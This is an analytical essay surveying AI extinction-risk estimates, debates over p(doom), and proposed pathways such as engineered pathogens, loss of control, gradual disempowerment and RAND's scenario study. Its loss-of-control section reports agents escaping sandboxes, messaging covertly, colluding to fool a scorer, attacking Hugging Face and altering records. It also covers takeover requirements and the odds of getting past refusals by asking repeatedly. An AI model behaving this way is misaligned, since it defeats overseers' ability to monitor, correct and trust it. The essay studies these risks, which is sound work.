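Newer estimates are often higher, but they come from very different groups of people. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in work on existential risk gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The audience at the Harvard book talk gave a mean of 50.5 percent before the event, more than a hundred times the superforecasters' typical answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between the Harvard mean and the 16.2 percent in Grace's survey partly to who chose to attend and partly to the added word "unimpeded" in the question.

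Asking a yes-or-no question gives yet another impression of the risk. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, Snoswell, Shafiabady and three other experts (2025) each answered the title question, and three of the five said no. They cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within three decades. Even if the risk were 20 percent, spread evenly over that period, humanity would have a 98 percent chance of surviving the first three years.

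Estimates may differ partly because experts haven't all met the same arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reported a survey of AI experts. (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Of those surveyed, 78 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on and gain resources. Many sceptics were therefore rejecting a conclusion without having seen a main argument for it, and some of the worried experts must have accepted it without having seen that argument either.

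In September 2026, Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade made news well beyond the field, including in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Unlike Grace's question, his estimate is specifically about death and has a time limit. Hubinger gave it as a personal view, and "more than 10 percent" has no upper limit. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter added that he considered current models low-risk, so a safe year with those models would not be evidence against his estimate.

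Others went further. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two of their estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent, with no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's estimate is the easiest to test, since three safe years under those conditions would be strong evidence against it. If governments regulate AI in that time, though, it can't be tested. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He gave no number.

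In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35 percent of Grace's respondents had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions differ, so this may not be a real change of mind, though some shift seems likely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), also from November, posed Grace's first question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and their answer was twice the human median. The models learned from text in which people argue about these numbers, so their answer probably repeats human opinion and adds little independent evidence.

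### Do the numbers mean anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they considered how a forecaster might justify a number to someone who doubts it. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases of extinction from AI, or of anything much like it. An astronomer can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often a large one will hit, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

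A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of very small risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 percent and so greatly exaggerates the rarest dangers. Their forecasts differ on only about one event in 100, and with a common scoring method the first forecaster's average advantage is on the order of 0.01², or one part in 10,000. Random variation in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so detecting an advantage that small takes on the order of 1 / 0.01⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. With another common method it takes a trillion. The true risk could therefore be one in a million when a superforecaster says 0.38 percent, and no record of forecasting elections and wars would reveal the error.

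They also argued that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and that a guess isn't one. They thought the published estimates of the risk were probably too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

This led them to praise the 2023 statement, despite strongly disagreeing with its substance. They called it "admirably blunt" because it expressed the signers' fear without first turning it into a percentage. The statement could not have satisfied both the critics who complained that it had no number and those who think such numbers are worthless.

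The usual answer is that governments have to decide anyway, and that every decision implies some estimate of the risk. For example, if each of eight billion lives is valued at $1 million, an $8 billion safety programme that would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth is worth its cost when the risk is above 1 in 100,000. A minister who rejects the programme as too expensive is treating the risk as smaller than that, even if she has never named a figure. The XPT's experts put the risk at 3 percent and its superforecasters at 0.38 percent, so the programme would be well worth its cost on either estimate. It would not be on Ng's estimate of 1 in 10 million.

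By the same arithmetic, a halt to AI development that cost $40 trillion in lost growth and halved the risk would be worth its cost only if the risk were above 1 percent. The experts' risk estimate would justify the halt, but the superforecasters' would not. A very rough estimate can therefore justify cheap precautions, while Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against expensive ones, the policies that worried them most. They recommended measures that help across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

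A reader of their essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, the authors can't be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, let alone that it would make extinction *more* likely, as they had also written. The reader thought that good policies should work whether the risk is high or low. This seems right, and it shows how hard it is to argue about policy without relying on some estimate of the risk.

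Another reader asked what p(doom) assumes people will do. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit if nobody deflects it. But AI companies already try to make their products controllable, so it is unclear what "if nobody does anything" would mean for AI. Someone may say 5 percent because they expect governments to act in time, and a government that relaxed because the figure was low would have misunderstood it. To be useful, a figure has to include the condition it depends on, as Williams's did.

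Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, offers a way to show how much of an estimate rests on ignorance. Suppose a die has a star on one face, nothing on two others, and three hidden faces. Lohn would report 1/6 for a star, 2/6 against and 3/6 unknown. A single estimate of 1 in 3, based on the visible faces, would not show that only one face in six is known to have a star and that up to four could have one.

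Lohn applies this to a group of worried forecasters who put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 25 percent, 250 times the estimate from a group of sceptics. One worried forecaster might mean 25 percent for, 75 percent against and nothing unknown. Another might mean 0.1 percent for, 0.3 percent against and 99.6 percent unknown. Both say "25 percent" because the ratio of evidence for to evidence against is the same, but the second admits to knowing almost nothing. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe happening. Experts would still have to answer from judgment, and they could be as wrong about their ignorance as about the risk. But they would struggle to answer either question without describing at least one way the catastrophe might happen.

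## Which pathways to extinction have been spelled out, and do they hold up?

When the 2023 statement appeared, the Center for AI Safety's website already listed eight risks from AI: weaponization, misinformation, proxy gaming, enfeeblement, value lock-in, emergent goals, deception and power-seeking. Nello Cristianini found only one item on this list that might cause human extinction. In proxy gaming, a system pursues a measurable stand-in for what people want, as when a video site maximizes the hours people watch instead of their satisfaction. Enfeeblement means that people hand so much work to machines that they can no longer run their own affairs. Value lock-in means that a small group uses AI to impose its values permanently. Emergent goals are aims that a system develops without anyone intending it.

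Cristianini was right that weaponization is the only item that directly involves killing people. Misinformation, enfeeblement and value lock-in leave most people alive, though a permanent lock-in would be an existential catastrophe. Proxy gaming, emergent goals, deception and power-seeking make a system harder to control, but the system may not have harmed anyone yet. With these four items, CAIS had listed the early steps of a pathway without naming the outcome.

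The examples that Dan Hendrycks emailed to CBS News on the day of the statement's release also described outcomes short of extinction. He wrote that if people became so dependent on AI that they couldn't switch it off, the result could be "humanity losing control over our own future", which people could survive.

A week later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) explained in its newsletter how dangerous drives might arise without anyone building them in. Natural selection works on any population whose members differ, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates, and CAIS thought AI systems met all three conditions. Companies copy the systems that do best, so one that tends to preserve itself and gain power might spread at the expense of more docile ones. This is a reply to Zador and LeCun's point that machines haven't evolved a drive to dominate. But companies choose which systems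 to copy, and few customers want one that ignores instructions, so selection could instead favor docile systems, as it did when people bred dogs from wolves.

CAIS gave its fullest account later that month. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted the dangers into four categories by cause:

| Category | What goes wrong | How badly it could end |
|---|---|---|
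| Malicious use | Terrorists use AI to make pathogens, someone releases a hostile AI, or a government uses AI for censorship and surveillance | A pandemic that kills billions and possibly everyone, or a permanent tyranny |
| AI race | Companies and armies rush out unsafe systems and leave more and more decisions to them | Mass unemployment, automated war or, in the long run, the displacement of humanity |
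| Organizational risks | A developer has an accident, or thieves steal its model | A serious accident, and extinction only if the escaped model sets off another of the dangers |
| Rogue AIs | People lose control of systems more intelligent than they are | Extinction, or survival without control |

Only malicious use and rogue AIs lead fairly directly to extinction. An AI race or a careless developer mostly makes those two more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues also counted a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, and noted that some of their scenarios were incompatible with others. To see whether any pathway ends in extinction, one has to follow it step by step.

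### An engineered pathogen

For an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, someone who wants to kill everyone has to design it with AI's help, then make and release it. The pathogen has to spread faster than health authorities can respond and reach even the people who hide.

Some people have a motive to cause human extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues began with Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed thirteen people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 because it wanted to bring about the end of the world. Aum had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its earlier attempts to use germs had killed nobody, so the case also shows that a group with the motive can still fail to produce a working weapon.

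AI might shorten that distance. Hendrycks and colleagues cited an estimate that 30,000 people had the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens, and argued that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number. If AI gave three million people the same ability, the chance would rise a hundredfold. This calculation is very rough, because the 30,000 have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice, while newcomers using AI might be more reckless but also clumsier. And having more people who could start a pandemic wouldn't make any one pathogen more likely to kill everybody.

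AI companies now take the early steps seriously. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent two months later. Neither company had shown that its model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, but neither could confidently rule it out. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that AI could help "people with minimal expertise" create biological threats, and reports Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98 percent of bioweapons requests.

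At a refusal rate of 98 percent, someone who asked 50 times would have about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.98^50), if each refusal were independent of the others. One answer would not give that person a weapon. Even a model with extensive knowledge of biology may be unable to get a beginner through months of laboratory work, and the companies' evidence on this comes largely from tests of their own products.

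The last step, from mass death to extinction, is the weakest. Hendrycks and colleagues compared an engineered pandemic with the Black Death, which by their figures killed 200 million people, the equivalent of four billion today. That would be the worst disaster in history, but half of humanity would survive. They also noted that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. The other half had avoided infection up to then, even though most people were going about their lives, and people would take far more trouble to avoid a germ that killed everyone it infected.

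The paper includes a story about a bioterrorist attack, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately kept vague so that it wouldn't inspire a real one. Critics who want every step of this pathway are therefore asking for details that a responsible biologist wouldn't publish. The risk of inspiring an attack is a good reason to leave out how to make the germ, but a weaker reason to leave out whether it would kill everyone, because a writer can discuss whether people on remote islands would survive without giving those instructions.

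### Loss of control

AI might also cause extinction even if no human wanted it. An AI system would have to acquire an aim that conflicts with human interests, become able to plan over long periods, and hide what it was doing. It would have to escape the computers its makers control and gain enough power over the physical world to defeat people who resisted. It would then have to kill everyone, either deliberately or by using up something they needed.

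*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence in February. According to Axios's summary, it found that the AI systems of the day couldn't cause humanity to lose control. Axios added that to do that, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. The finding carries some weight because the report's contributors disagree about extinction. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who fears it, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think governments should ignore the published estimates of the risk.

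Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which showed that AI already had some of these abilities. The most detailed outside account of the break-in is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved and why.

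Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, summarized their findings under the same title. OpenAI had put each agent in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and given it a test of hacking skill. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages and used it to cheat together. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also tried to make their cheating look honest and, in some cases, to alter the records of what they had done.

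This is evidence that agents can get around their confinement, work together for days and try to hide what they had done, but not that they have an aim that conflicts with human survival. The agents were pursuing a good score, and according to Greenblatt they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

Some agents ended their own runs to send information back to the rest. They served their goal better by stopping, whereas people who fear loss of control usually expect an AI to resist being switched off. This fits the reasoning behind that expectation, which treats staying on only as a means to an end, but it should worry anyone who predicts an AI's behavior by assuming it wants to survive.

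The episode also bears on Andrew Ng's assumption that other leading AI systems would almost certainly stop one that was trying to destroy humanity. Hundreds of agents at OpenAI joined in, but one internal model accounted for nearly all the activity, so the agents were more like copies of one system than independent systems that could stop one another. Nobody knows whether a rival company's AI would have helped the agents, ignored them or raised the alarm.

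The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, not just OpenAI. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and feared that it might be the last. That was a personal opinion, and the investigation doesn't show how much warning people will get.

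The weakest step in these pathways today is physical. The agents ran on chips and electricity that people supplied, and they would have stopped if someone had cut the power. An AI that killed those people would have to run the power stations and replace its worn-out chips without them, which no AI can do yet. The next weakest step is the assumption that an AI would pursue an aim that leads to extinction. Systems that cheat for a better score have shown that they will break rules, but many kinds of rule-breaking would not cause extinction.

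### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a pathway to extinction that requires neither a plot by AI systems nor a sudden leap in their abilities. David Krueger, who said he had initiated the 2023 statement, is a co-author.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think people have more influence, which we hardly notice, because the systems can't work without them. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' wages has a reason to educate them. One that needs soldiers has to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and tend to listen to them less. If AI did most of the work,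 produced most of the tax revenue and staffed the police, every government might be in that position, even if it still held elections.

This could happen without anyone wanting it, because a company that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Companies that profit from AI can then spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion.

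Kulveit and colleagues expect readers to ask why people wouldn't notice and stop it. They answer that a remedy in one place tends to create a weakness in another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs them.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes between relative and absolute disempowerment. As an invented example, suppose an economy produces $100 trillion a year, all of which goes to people. AI then raises output tenfold, while people's share falls to 10 percent. They still have $100 trillion to spend, so they are no poorer, but nine-tenths of output now goes elsewhere. This is *relative* disempowerment. Now suppose AI operations also bid up the price of land and energy until food costs five times as much. The same money then buys only a fifth as much food. If that isn't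 enough to live on, people's disempowerment is *absolute*, even though the economy is ten times larger than before.

The weakest step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument is the one from powerlessness to extinction. They wrote only that the process they describe "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes". Most of their paper describes people who have lost control of their future but are still alive, which would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction.

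Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tried to supply the missing mechanism in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They cite the 2023 statement and say they wrote the paper because so many people respond to such warnings by asking "But how?" They sort the possible answers by who, if anyone, intends to kill: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or the AI itself. They tell a story for each.

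In the scenario where nobody intends extinction, robots gain legal rights, take over most jobs and come to outnumber people as voters and customers. Solar panels become more profitable than crops, so farming ends in one region after another. People protest, but nobody needs their work or votes any more, and most of those who are left starve.

The five categories cover every case, because any mass killing is either intended or not, but that doesn't make any of the five likely. Critch and Tsimerman also count the death of "almost all" humans as omnicide, which is less than extinction. Some people survive in the stories about starvation, automated war and a desperate company's bioweapon, and "most or all" die in the one about terrorists. Only the last story, in which AI systems build an economy that doesn't need people and then harvest every living thing for fuel and materials, clearly ends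 with everyone dead.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that writers on gradual disempowerment include every kind of feedback that makes things worse and none that makes them better, so the societies they describe slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He doubts that people would be so passive. People act on what they expect, as when customers rush to withdraw their money after hearing that their bank may fail. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could set off a social upheaval before the AI arrives, though he doesn't promise that the upheaval would be peaceful or that it would help.

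He is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who devote a whole section to checks and balances. They expect resistance but argue that it will fail, partly because a state with AI police could foresee a protest and prevent it. The disagreement is about timing, because a strike works only while somebody needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise for years as AI spreads, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. If that is right, people would feel they were doing well for most of the time they could still have stopped it.

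More of this pathway can be measured than of the others. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, and how much popular culture people still create. If AI spread widely and people kept their influence in all three areas, that would count against the theory. But these measures could show only that people were losing influence, not that the loss would kill them.

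### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

RAND, an American research organization known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, first asked what could kill every human being and then what AI would need to bring that about. It published its report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American.

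Vermeer and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. A single good scenario would refute this, so it was the kind of testable claim that Marc Andreessen wanted from people who warn of extinction, although "conclusively" set a high bar. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a catastrophe with survivors.

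They examined three methods. The conclusions below come from Vermeer and from the report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

| Method | What AI would have to do | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Get a place in the chain of command, deceive the people in it, or take over their systems | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Obtain or design germs, make and spread them, then find and kill isolated groups | Unable to say whether it is likely, or to rule it out |
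| Geoengineering | Secretly organize the production of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

The team thought even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would leave survivors. It found pathogens harder to dismiss. Vermeer calculated that a pathogen with a 99.99 percent fatality rate would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An attack would have to kill over 99.99994 percent of eight billion people to leave fewer than 5,000.

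The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably get close to 100 percent lethality, but that wouldn't be enough to cause extinction. If one person in 10,000 never caught the disease, 800,000 would survive however deadly it was. An AI would have to find and kill them using robots or human helpers while the people who ran its power supply were dying.

Geoengineering was the surprising pathway. The team estimated that a few hundred million tonnes of the most powerful greenhouse gases, less than the weight of plastic produced each year, could make the whole Earth too hot to live on. These gases last for centuries or longer, and industry already knows how to make them. Unlike a germ, the heat would reach everyone, including the last survivors on remote islands.

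The scenario's main weakness is that it would be hard to keep secret. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that someone was emitting about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of CFC-11, a gas that most of the world had agreed to stop making, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. They took about five years to notice the emissions. But the scenario needs more than 10,000 times as much gas, and an AI that stored it before releasing it would have to hide an enormous number of tanks.

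RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these methods: the objective of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep operating without them. The objective may be the easiest to supply. About a month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, someone set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity, and it looked up nuclear weapons and posted some tweets.

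Vermeer wrote that none of the scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be immensely hard to carry out, but also that "it is not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone. The RAND team was sceptical and had looked for reasons to dismiss the danger, so its conclusion that it could not fully dismiss it is more persuasive than the same conclusion from people who already feared extinction. The point about accidents applies only to the three methods the team studied, so it doesn't rule out the slow starvation in Critch and Tsimerman's story, which requires no intention to kill.

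Cristianini had complained that a warning without a pathway left the public helpless. The RAND study named some pathways, and its precautions followed more or less directly from them. Vermeer recommended fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics and more research on AI safety. He opposed shutting AI down because people value its benefits.

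The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit in Amsterdam, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the RAND team had made the task look harder than it is. Conquerors rarely kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one in every 8,000 Dutch people. An AI might take control of the world with a similar show of force, and could then kill people by any means, without needing to hurry. The Observatory also asked why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods that occurred to researchers at RAND.

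When one reader asked for a concrete strategy, the answer in the comments was that an AI in control could order some people to kill the others, or have a small group make weapons and use them on everyone. Both examples assume that the AI has already taken over. If it has, the argument is good. An AI that already ruled the world wouldn't have to hide its plans and could take decades to find the last survivors, so two of the greatest obstacles in RAND's scenarios would shrink. But the Dutch surrendered to people who could occupy their country, and an AI would need soldiers of some kind, human or mechanical, to do the same. The Observatory's version also needs a reason for the AI to kill people who have already surrendered. The Germans had no reason to kill all the Dutch, most of whom survived the war.

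### How much do physical limits protect us?

Four AI researchers raised the physical obstacles in Noema magazine in 2023, two years before RAND did. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accepted that a superintelligent AI might be possible and that extinction was "not an impossibility", but they thought extinction extremely unlikely. They argued that intelligence doesn't decide whether one species wipes out another. Species do that by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment, and the researchers argued that AI wasn't in a position to do any of these by itself.

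AI gets its energy, chips and raw materials from people. It could do without people only if machines took over mining, shipping, power generation, chipmaking, construction and the logistics connecting them. Until then, a superintelligent AI would know that it needed us, much as we need the plants that make our oxygen. Full automation would also take a long time, and every major step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could see the danger coming and intervene.

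Their main premise has held up well. Machines still can't mine ore, build a chip factory and run a power grid without people, so the ability to sustain itself remains the hardest of RAND's four requirements for an AI to meet. But if an AI needed ten million technicians and miners, that dependence would give it no reason to spare anyone else. Nor would it protect anyone from an AI that overlooked its dependence, or from a person who used AI to kill and didn't care whether the AI survived.

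Later events have weakened several of the other premises. Richards and colleagues wrote that AI was easily fooled and sometimes failed to draw basic logical conclusions. That was fair of the chatbots of 2023, but not of agents that can solve the Navier–Stokes problem. They also wrote that AI didn't compete with people for resources. In 2025 the official monitor of PJM, the largest American power grid, blamed data centers for most of a steep rise in the price of guaranteed capacity, which households help to pay. For now this is competition between groups of people, since people still decide to build the data centers, but it is the same kind of bidding that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

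The checkpoints also look less dependable. A checkpoint helps only if somebody is watching it, and according to Greenblatt, OpenAI says its agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training as early as May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The physical checkpoints may still work where the digital ones failed, because a new robot factory is much easier to see than a message between two programs, but only if people are willing to stop a factory that is making money.

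Richards and colleagues also argued that if AI researchers really expected extinction, they would want AI research to stop or to come under controls like those on nuclear weapons. Most researchers apparently wanted neither, so at some level they must have thought the danger remote. This argument was reasonable in 2023. But by November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work, so the same reasoning now suggests that researchers do not think the danger remote.

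Their best historical example doesn't support their case either. To show that a less intelligent species can wipe out a more intelligent one, they cited the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, which may have changed the atmosphere and helped to kill three-quarters of all species. Any harm the plants did was unintended. If extinctions usually happen this way, people should worry less about a hostile AI and more about an industry that changes the planet as a side effect.

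### Links that nobody has tested

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about the early links. Companies have tested what their models know about biology, and the events at OpenAI have shown that agents can escape confinement and cooperate. There is far less evidence about the later links, and some of it will never exist, because nobody can run an experiment to find out whether the last people on Earth would survive. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on the possible causes, concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but "cannot be ruled out". It is hard to see how anyone could be more definite about this last link.

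Researchers can partly test whether AI systems form lasting aims of their own by giving a model many different tasks and checking whether it keeps pursuing the same thing when that no longer improves its score. The agents at OpenAI were all trying to pass a test, so their behaviour can't show whether they had any aim beyond passing it.

Testing whether machines can keep running without people would be easier still, and much safer than waiting to find out. A company could keep people out of a data center and its power plant and see how long the machines kept both running. If something broke after a week that only a person could fix, Richards and colleagues' argument would remain a good one for some time. If the machines lasted several years and made their own spare parts, the strongest physical obstacle to an AI takeover would be starting to weaken.

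## Does AI belong in a list with pandemics and nuclear war?

The RAND team studied pathogens and nuclear war as methods that an AI might use to kill everyone. The signers of the 2023 statement treated pandemics and nuclear war as separate dangers, and called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a priority alongside them. Some critics thought this comparison overstated AI's importance, while others, including two of the signers, thought it greatly understated the danger.

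### Important, but urgent?

In an essay published the day the statement came out, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued that a global priority must be urgent as well as important, and that pandemics and nuclear war plainly were both. People were still in the middle of a pandemic, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. Lazar and his colleagues said that if the signers believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If the signers thought the danger was further off, as Lazar and his colleagues guessed, the harm AI was already doing should come first.

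They also read "extinction from AI" as suggesting a machine that acts by itself. They wrote that any harm a rogue machine might do would be far more likely to come earlier from a "rogue human" using AI. And they distrusted the company heads, who were best placed to use AI to gain wealth and power, and whose proposals for regulating future rogue systems might protect that position.

Their pandemic example was already a little out of date, since the World Health Organization had ended its global emergency for COVID-19 25 days earlier. A bigger problem is that they considered only two cases, a danger that is about to arrive and one that can wait. Some dangers are years away but also take years to prevent. If a city expects a great flood in 20 years and needs 15 years to build a barrier, it has to start within five. If the barrier takes only two years to build, the city can wait 18 years. The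 2023 statement gave neither the date of the danger nor the time needed to prevent it, so readers can't tell from it how urgent the problem is.

Soroush Pour, a technologist on sabbatical to study the risk, replied to Lazar and colleagues on 1 June 2023 that Demis Hassabis expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people) within a decade, and Geoffrey Hinton within 20 years. Pour thought that making such systems safe might be the hardest problem humanity had ever faced, so it would be too risky to wait and then react. This is the right kind of answer, although he didn't estimate how long the work would take. The predicted dates have also moved closer. Krueger (2026) expected AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years if nobody changed course.

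Pour also explained why a frightened company head might keep the data centres running. A company that stops alone lets a less careful rival take the lead, so only an agreement among all of them would help. That is a fair reason not to stop alone, but it doesn't explain why the company heads didn't ask governments to stop all the companies at once. Pour's model for an agreement was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which he described as a body designed to prevent extinction through nuclear war. Its inspectors mainly check that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and it has no power over the American and Russian arsenals. An AI agency with the same limits might have no power over the most advanced developers.

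He was less convincing when he argued that extinction is "categorically" more important than harms such as inequality because people can recover from those. People couldn't recover from a permanent dictatorship either. The argument also ignores probability. By the same reasoning, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would matter more than a famine that is certain to kill a million people.

Dan Hendrycks of CAIS answered the complaint about present harms by writing that societies can manage several risks at once, so the choice was "yes/and" rather than "either/or". He thought it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. He told O'Brien that nobody was claiming ChatGPT posed this kind of danger, and that the aim was to address the risks before they became catastrophes.

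The Zurich experiments support Hendrycks on the question of attention, since apocalyptic warnings didn't make readers forget AI's present harms. But parliamentary time and research money are limited, and calling something a priority means putting it ahead of something else. Lazar and colleagues were closer to Hendrycks than the argument suggests. They accepted that extreme future risks should be part of the discussion, as long as they didn't dominate it, and they wanted institutions that would reduce existing risks and also be ready for new ones. A duty to report serious AI accidents would serve both aims.

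### Borrowed credibility

Sasha Luccioni, then a researcher at Hugging Face, objected that putting a hypothetical risk in the same sentence as tangible ones gives it more credibility. Nearly everyone who read the statement in May 2023 had just lived through a pandemic, whereas runaway AI had never caused a disaster.

Bruce Schneier, for example, signed because of the comparison and overlooked the word "extinction". If CAIS had instead written "alongside other extinction risks such as asteroid impacts", readers would probably have concluded that the signers thought extinction from AI was remote. An asteroid would have been a closer match in severity, because one about ten kilometres wide probably killed the dinosaurs, and another that size might kill us. But *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, cites an estimate that the chance of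 an asteroid wider than one kilometre hitting the Earth in the coming century is 1 in 120,000.

People expect they might see a pandemic or nuclear war in their lifetimes. By listing AI with these risks, CAIS gave readers an impression of how likely extinction from AI was without stating a probability that signers would have to defend.

The comparison isn't necessarily misleading. If the risk is as large as some signers think, a comparison with familiar dangers conveys its size better than a comparison with asteroids would. Luccioni's objection is strongest if the risk is tiny, and readers can't tell from the statement whether it is. Researchers could at least measure how much credibility the comparison adds by showing half of a random sample the full statement and the other half a version that stops after "global priority". Rethink Priorities showed its respondents only the full statement,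 so its poll doesn't measure this.

### Known mechanisms and a historical record

Pandemics and nuclear war also differ from AI in that people know how they kill and have seen them cause mass deaths. Doctors can measure how many people each patient infects and what share of patients die. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites estimates that the 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population, and that diseases carried by European colonists killed 90 percent of the Indigenous people of the Americas. Nuclear weapons destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

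The historical record is a much better guide to the risk of pandemics than to the risk of nuclear war, however. No two countries have fought a war in which both used nuclear weapons, and the 81 years since 1945 provide little evidence of how likely such a war is. If the chance had been 1 percent every year, the world would have had a 44 percent chance of avoiding one for all 81 years (0.99^81). Yet over a century, a risk of 1 percent a year adds up to a 63 percent chance of such a war.

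Scientists also disagree about how many people a nuclear war would kill. The worst forecasts depend on nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the work of one team, which estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, and a war between Russia and the United States more than five billion. Another team predicted a milder outcome because it expected much less soot to reach the upper atmosphere.

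Estimates for nuclear war therefore depend on models and judgment too. But scientists can count the warheads, calculate the blast and compare the predicted cooling with the cooling after volcanic eruptions. People know more about nuclear war than about extinction from AI mainly because they understand the mechanism. The historical record adds much less to that knowledge.

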